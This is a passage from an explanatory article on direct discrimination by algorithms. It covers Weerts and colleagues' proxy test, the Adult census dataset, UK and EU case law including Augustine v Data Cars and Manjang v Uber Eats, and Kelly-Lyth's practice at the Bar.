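In the 2024 paper, lead author Hilde Weerts of Eindhoven University of Technology and colleagues try to specify what that evidence should be. They cover only inherent direct discrimination. They explain that judges have dealt with subconscious bias intuitively and have left no clear test to apply to a machine.

They divide the problem into two parts taken from computer science. Proxy capacity is how far a protected characteristic can be recovered from another variable or set of variables. Proxy use is how far a model relies on such a variable to produce its output. A claimant needs both. A photograph of a face usually reveals skin colour, so it has proxy capacity for race, but a model that processes the photograph may not use that information.

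#### How close must the link be?

British courts require an "exact correspondence" between the criterion and the protected characteristic. In *James v Eastleigh* (1990), a council let people into its swimming pool free once they reached the state retirement age, which was 60 for women and 65 for men. Mr James's complaint succeeded because men aged 60 to 64 had to pay when women of the same age did not. It made no difference that older men got in free, because the rule disadvantaged only men.

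The EU's Court of Justice has been less strict about how closely a criterion must match a protected characteristic. In *WABE* (2021), it held that a ban on all visible religious, political and philosophical signs at work was not direct discrimination on grounds of religion, since anyone may have a religion or belief. But a ban on only large, conspicuous signs could be direct discrimination, because some religions require conspicuous signs such as headscarves. As Weerts and colleagues observe, people also wear large signs for political reasons, so the match was not exact.

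In 2023 Kelly-Lyth treated it as an open question whether an overlap of 80% or 90% would be enough. The 2024 paper rejects a percentage test and instead requires a deterministic link, which these cases share. This means that the criterion would not have applied but for the claimant's protected characteristic. Mr James would have reached retirement age if he had been a woman. A Muslim woman can say that she would not wear a headscarf but for her religion, and it doesn't matter that many Muslim women don't wear one.

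*Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* gives the example of a minimum height for shop staff. A woman who is too short would probably, but not certainly, have been taller as a man. Because the link between sex and height is only probabilistic, the rule falls under the law on indirect rather than direct discrimination.

This rule explains the decided cases better than any percentage would, but Weerts and colleagues inferred it themselves. They say that no court has spelled it out, and they know of no earlier scholar who had. Some philosophers and social scientists also object to the "but for" question, arguing that sex and race shape too much of a person's life for anyone to change one of them and hold everything else constant. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge the objection but follow the courts, which routinely make such comparisons.

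#### Was the criterion a reason?

A "but for" link is not enough to establish use. The paper imagines a woman who works at a women-only gym and steals from a bag in the changing room. She would not have been there but for her sex, yet the gym dismisses her for theft. In the British case *B v A*, a manager dismissed an employee after their romantic relationship ended. Her claim of direct sex discrimination failed because the reason for her dismissal was the breakdown of the relationship.

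For software with simple inputs, the test is fairly easy. The investigator changes the girls' school to a boys' school, runs the application again and sees whether the score rises from 68 to 72. This needs access to the model. The test is much harder with video or writing style, because the investigator has to produce a version of the applicant that differs only in sex.

### What the *Adult* dataset shows

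Weerts and colleagues apply the capacity test to *Adult*, a standard dataset of 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, which researchers use to train models to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They begin with mutual information, which here runs from 0 (knowing one variable tells you nothing about the other) to 1 (the two are interchangeable). The variable most closely associated with sex is "relationship" (to the householder), at only 0.271. For race, it is native country, at 0.094. On their own, these low scores could suggest that the data contain no serious proxies.

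The individual categories look very different:

| Category | People in it | What they have in common |
|---|---|---|
| Husband | 19,716 | 19,715 men and 1 woman |
| Wife | 2,331 | 2,328 women and 3 men |
| Born in Laos | 23 | All in the census's Asian and Pacific Islander category |

The score for "relationship" is low because other categories, such as "own child", include many people of both sexes. But "Husband" and "Wife" are almost perfect proxies for sex, and the four exceptions may well be recording errors. The two categories are also gendered by definition, so a husband would not have been in his category but for his sex. Weerts and colleagues consider both almost certainly inextricably linked to sex.

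Laos has a higher correlation (100%) than "Wife" (99.9%), but the legal case for direct discrimination is weaker. The data include only 23 people from Laos, which is too few to establish much, and nobody can say that a person would have come from another country but for their race. In *Jyske Finans* (2017), the Court of Justice refused to presume that everyone from one country has the same ethnic origin. An auditor who relied on correlation alone would wrongly flag Laos ahead of "Wife".

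Finding complex proxies is harder. One method is to test how well a second model can predict sex from the suspect variables. But there are many combinations to try, and some will appear to predict sex by chance. With 1,000 unrelated combinations and the usual 5% significance threshold, about 50 would. Location data are an extreme case, since advertising technology that is accurate to a metre can distinguish the men's toilets from the women's.

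The authors acknowledge that their test identifies only the clearest cases, and that a model that passes may still discriminate directly in some other way. They worry that companies will treat a pass as a certificate anyway, which seems likely because companies would want one.

### How other scholars have responded

Holli Sargeant and Måns Magnusson accept the 2022 paper's central point in *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems*, which they presented in 2025. They quote the paper on the breadth of direct discrimination and say that the assumption that direct discrimination matters less for algorithms is "incorrect". But they keep to the strict British test, which they say requires the claimant to show that the decision referred to a protected characteristic or to an exact proxy for one. That test covers the girls' school but probably not software that has picked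 up a manager's preference for slow speech.

Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, argue that direct discrimination occurs when the decision-maker treats someone adversely and regards her protected characteristic as a factor in favour of doing so. This rival theory is general and not a reply to Kelly-Lyth, but it would be even less favourable to her argument. A retailer that has never looked inside its software doesn't regard attendance at a girls' school as a reason for anything, and it is doubtful whether software can regard something as a reason. However, *James* is hard to fit into their theory, because the council was only trying to help pensioners.

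Kelly-Lyth has not become more definite. Her slides from September 2025 list "Inherently discriminatory algorithms?" and "Automating subjective discrimination?" as questions.

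## Practice as a barrister at Blackstone Chambers, from 2022

Kelly-Lyth had been a barrister for three years when she gave that talk in September 2025. Her practice is much broader than her research, and none of the cases on her chambers' profile is about a biased algorithm. But in August 2026 she was junior counsel for the winning side in a Supreme Court case about part-time drivers, and the judgment supports part of her theory of direct discrimination.

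### Qualifying as a barrister

Barristers in England argue cases in court and give specialist advice, usually on a solicitor's instructions. After a law degree or a conversion course, a would-be barrister joins one of the four Inns of Court, professional societies in London, and takes the Bar course. Her Inn then "calls" her to the Bar, but she cannot practise independently until she completes pupillage, normally a year of supervised training. Most pupils hope it will lead to a tenancy, a permanent place in a set of chambers. Members are self-employed, so although they share premises and clerks, they don't share a client list as partners in a law firm do.

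Kelly-Lyth joined Middle Temple, which gave her its top award for the Bar course, the Queen's Scholarship. According to her Blackstone Chambers CV, this goes to the single best candidate. She took the course at City, passed with distinction and won Middle Temple prizes for mooting (arguing mock appeals). She was called to the Bar in 2022. As a pupil, she worked on the phone hacking litigation against Mirror Group Newspapers. She still listed Oxford as her affiliation on her 2023 papers, but listed Blackstone on the 2024 paper on proxies.

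### Data protection and employment cases

From October 2023 to January 2024, Kelly-Lyth was on secondment to the enforcement and litigation teams of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the regulator she had wanted to run her transparent recruitment scheme. According to Blackstone Chambers, she worked on advertising technology, data security, transfers of data abroad and the minimum standard for data protection impact assessments, which the scheme would have encouraged employers to publish. She also helped the ICO defend how it handles complaints.

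Kelly-Lyth has continued this kind of work in the tribunals. Under section 166 of the Data Protection Act 2018, someone who has complained to the Information Commissioner's Office and heard nothing can ask a tribunal to order it to progress the complaint. In one such case, she appeared alone in the Upper Tribunal and successfully opposed the complainants' application for permission to appeal. She also regularly acts for the BBC in disputes over information rights.

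She has acted for both workers and employers in employment cases. Blackstone Chambers lists among her clients a claimant whose case for unfair dismissal and unpaid wages settled, and an employer that had an unfair dismissal claim struck out because it was late. She also helped draft a law firm's defence to claims that included indirect discrimination and failure to make reasonable adjustments for disability.

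Kelly-Lyth's cases are not evidence of her own views. Under the "cab-rank rule", a barrister generally has to take a case in her field if she is free and the fee is reasonable, whatever she thinks of the client. A barrister who has written that employers should be easier to sue will therefore sometimes defend them.

### *Augustine v Data Cars*

Warren Augustine drove for Data Cars, a small private hire company, in 2016. Every driver paid £148 a week to use its booking system. Mr Augustine worked an average of 34.8 hours a week, so the fee cost him about £4.25 an hour. A driver who worked the average of 43.17 hours paid about £3.43 an hour, and the colleague Mr Augustine compared himself with, who drove for over 90 hours, paid no more than £1.64.

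Regulations made in 2000 prohibit treating part-time workers less favourably "on the ground that" they are part-time. The employment tribunal rejected Mr Augustine's claim, partly because part-time status was not the *sole* ground for the fee, which the company charged to earn revenue. The Employment Appeal Tribunal and most of the Court of Appeal thought the sole-ground test was wrong, but felt bound by a 2007 Scottish decision that had adopted it. Tristan Jones KC and Kelly-Lyth acted as Mr Augustine's barristers in the final appeal. Both sides had free representation.

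The UK Supreme Court unanimously ruled for Mr Augustine in *Augustine v Data Cars Limited* (2026). The EU agreement behind the regulations protects people treated worse "solely because they work part time". The British regulations omit "solely" and use a phrase from older equality law that had a settled meaning by 2000. Lady Simler held that part-time status need only be an effective cause of the treatment. She gave the example of an employer that denies a benefit to women over six feet tall, which would be sex discrimination even though a woman's height is also a reason she loses the benefit.

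The UK Supreme Court described this test as clear and authoritatively established, which supports the similar threshold of significant influence in the 2024 paper by Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues. The Equality Act says "because of" where the older laws said "on the ground of", but Parliament did not intend the new wording to change the test. So if software takes four points off for attending a girls' school, the retailer could not avoid liability by showing that the software mostly scored people on other things.

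Lady Simler also restated the distinction between inherent and subjective direct discrimination, citing the passage in *JFS* that the 2022 paper relied on. This helps Kelly-Lyth's theory only up to a point, because the court had no reason to consider how closely a criterion must be linked to a protected characteristic, or whether a biased manager's subconscious influence carries over to software trained on his decisions.

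Lady Simler's response to the company's excuses may be more useful. She thought the need for revenue was better seen as a possible justification for the fee than as a separate cause of it. A retailer might similarly say that its software marks down former pupils of girls' schools only because they sell less. If a court treated that as a justification, it would rarely be a defence to direct discrimination.

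The part-time regulations are unusual, however, because they allow an employer to justify direct discrimination, although Data Cars had chosen not to try. They also generally compare workers in proportion to their hours, so an identical fee counted as unequal treatment. By contrast, a fee that cost women more per hour would normally raise a question of indirect discrimination.

### Other work

Much of her remaining work is for large companies. According to Blackstone Chambers, she has acted for Visa in litigation over the fees retailers pay on card transactions, and for Microsoft against a claim worth roughly £1.7–2.1 billion over the licensing of Windows Server. She acted for British Airways when a claimant tried to recover compensation for delayed flights on behalf of millions of passengers. Her sports work includes McLaren's case against the racing driver Alex Palou.

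She has also acted for the claimant in *Al-Haq v Secretary of State for Business and Trade*, a challenge to the government's decision to maintain licences for arms sales to Israel. In other cases she has advised or assisted the Home Office and the Ministry of Justice.

### The 2025 talk

Kelly-Lyth returned to her research subject in September 2025 with a talk at the Academy of European Law, subtitled "Litigation in theory and practice". Her slides cover the two open questions about inherent and subjective direct discrimination and compare European with American law. According to the slides, it is contested whether disparate treatment, the American equivalent of direct discrimination, can include implicit bias, as the European concept does.

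The last part of the talk was about enforcement. Kelly-Lyth's slides list two GDPR routes to transparency: the "suitable safeguards" that Article 22 requires for solely automated decisions, and the right under Article 15(1)(h) to ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". In 2021 she had thought data protection rights were too individual to reveal how an employer treats a group. The second route had become considerably stronger by the time of the talk, but this objection still applies to it.

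### The right to an explanation

The change came from a dispute over a €10-a-month phone contract. An Austrian mobile operator turned down a customer, known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit inadequate. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent suggested that her credit was good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough, but she still could not get a proper one.

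In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions a genuine right to an explanation. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Sending the algorithm or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because the person could not be expected to follow either. The company must give an explanation even if the system is complex. It might be enough to tell the person how far different data about them would have changed the result.

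That last suggestion could help someone alleging direct discrimination. It is close to the 2024 paper's test of swapping the girls' school for a boys' school, which a claimant could not run without access to the model. An employer in the EU might now have to tell her the result. But the employer might instead pick a less embarrassing variation, such as two more years of sales experience, and the court did not say who chooses the variation.

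The ruling is less helpful for claims of indirect discrimination, which depend on how other people fared. An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted the company to hand over a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's assessment, so that she could check its account. The judges did not require the explanation to include such a list. If the information includes other people's data or trade secrets, the company must give it to the regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that national law cannot automatically exclude access when a trade secret is at stake. A company can therefore no longer avoid disclosure just by calling its software confidential, but a rejected applicant might have to go to court to get the comparison she needs.

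British courts may take the ruling into account, but since Brexit they don't have to follow it.

### *Manjang v Uber Eats*

The best-known British case on algorithmic discrimination at work ended without a ruling. Pa Edrissa Manjang, a courier in Oxfordshire, had to photograph his face to use the Uber Eats app. In 2021 Uber Eats removed him after a failed check, telling him it had found "continued mismatches" in his photographs. He alleged that the facial recognition software was racially discriminatory.

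Mr Manjang's case resembles the example in Kelly-Lyth's 2023 article of a black woman who fails an identity check at work. But he claimed indirect race discrimination, harassment and victimisation, according to the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P A Edrissa Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others*. The case would therefore probably not have tested her argument about direct discrimination even if it had gone to a full hearing.

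Uber asked the tribunal to strike out the claim or make Mr Manjang pay a deposit to continue. The judge refused in the Employment Tribunals' *Mr P E Manjang v Uber Eats UK Ltd Others* (2022), and the tribunal largely confirmed that ruling in 2023. The parties settled in March 2024, before a planned 17-day final hearing. Uber paid him but, according to the EHRC's *Artificial Intelligence, equality law and human rights*, did not admit liability. In BBC News's *Payout for Uber Eats driver over face scan bias case*, Uber said that people reviewed such decisions.

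The case is good evidence for Kelly-Lyth's view that information is the main obstacle. Uber Eats later restored Mr Manjang's access but never fully explained how it had reached that decision, according to the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) in *Uber Eats courier wins payout with help of equality watchdog*. Two and a half years after he brought the claim, it was still at a preliminary stage. The EHRC and his union funded his claim, and he said he could not have challenged Uber without them. The EHRC points out that a claimant may need to pay data scientists to analyse the software, and that employment tribunals do not generally make the loser pay the winner's costs.

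### Britain's rules since February 2026

Article 22, the other GDPR route in the talk, has changed in Britain. The law firm Kingsley Napley explains that since 5 February 2026, an employer may generally make solely automated decisions if it provides safeguards. It must be open about the automation, let the applicant contest the decision and let her request a human review, according to Blake Morgan's *When the computer says no*.

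Mondaq reports that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which made the change, kept stricter rules for special category data. That category includes data about race and health but not sex or age. A retailer whose software used an applicant's sex could therefore come under the looser rules, though the deduction would still breach the Equality Act. Applicants in Britain have mostly lost the protection against being judged by software alone but have kept the safeguards, which matter more for the transparency that Kelly-Lyth was discussing.

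Many employers do not seem to realise that they owe these safeguards. The ICO spoke to about 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 (Keystone Law, 2026) and published its findings on 31 March (A&O Shearman, *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*). The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers using automated recruitment are "likely" taking solely automated decisions, with fewer safeguards than the law requires. Most had believed that their software only supported a human decision, but in practice people did very little, especially in shortlisting.

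Thirty employers are too few to show how common this is nationally. But the finding makes it harder for the invented retailer to avoid the rules by having a manager glance at the list of 680 rejections. Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room* summarises the ICO's test, under which the reviewer must be able to influence the outcome before it takes effect and have the authority and competence to change it.

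The ICO also expects employers to test for bias regularly and review the results every month. A retailer that did so would have the 24% and 40% pass rates on file, and would struggle to claim later that it had not known about the gap. But as Mondaq describes it, the ICO expects employers to be open with jobseekers about how they use automation and how to challenge a decision. The retailer could do this without telling the rejected woman either figure.
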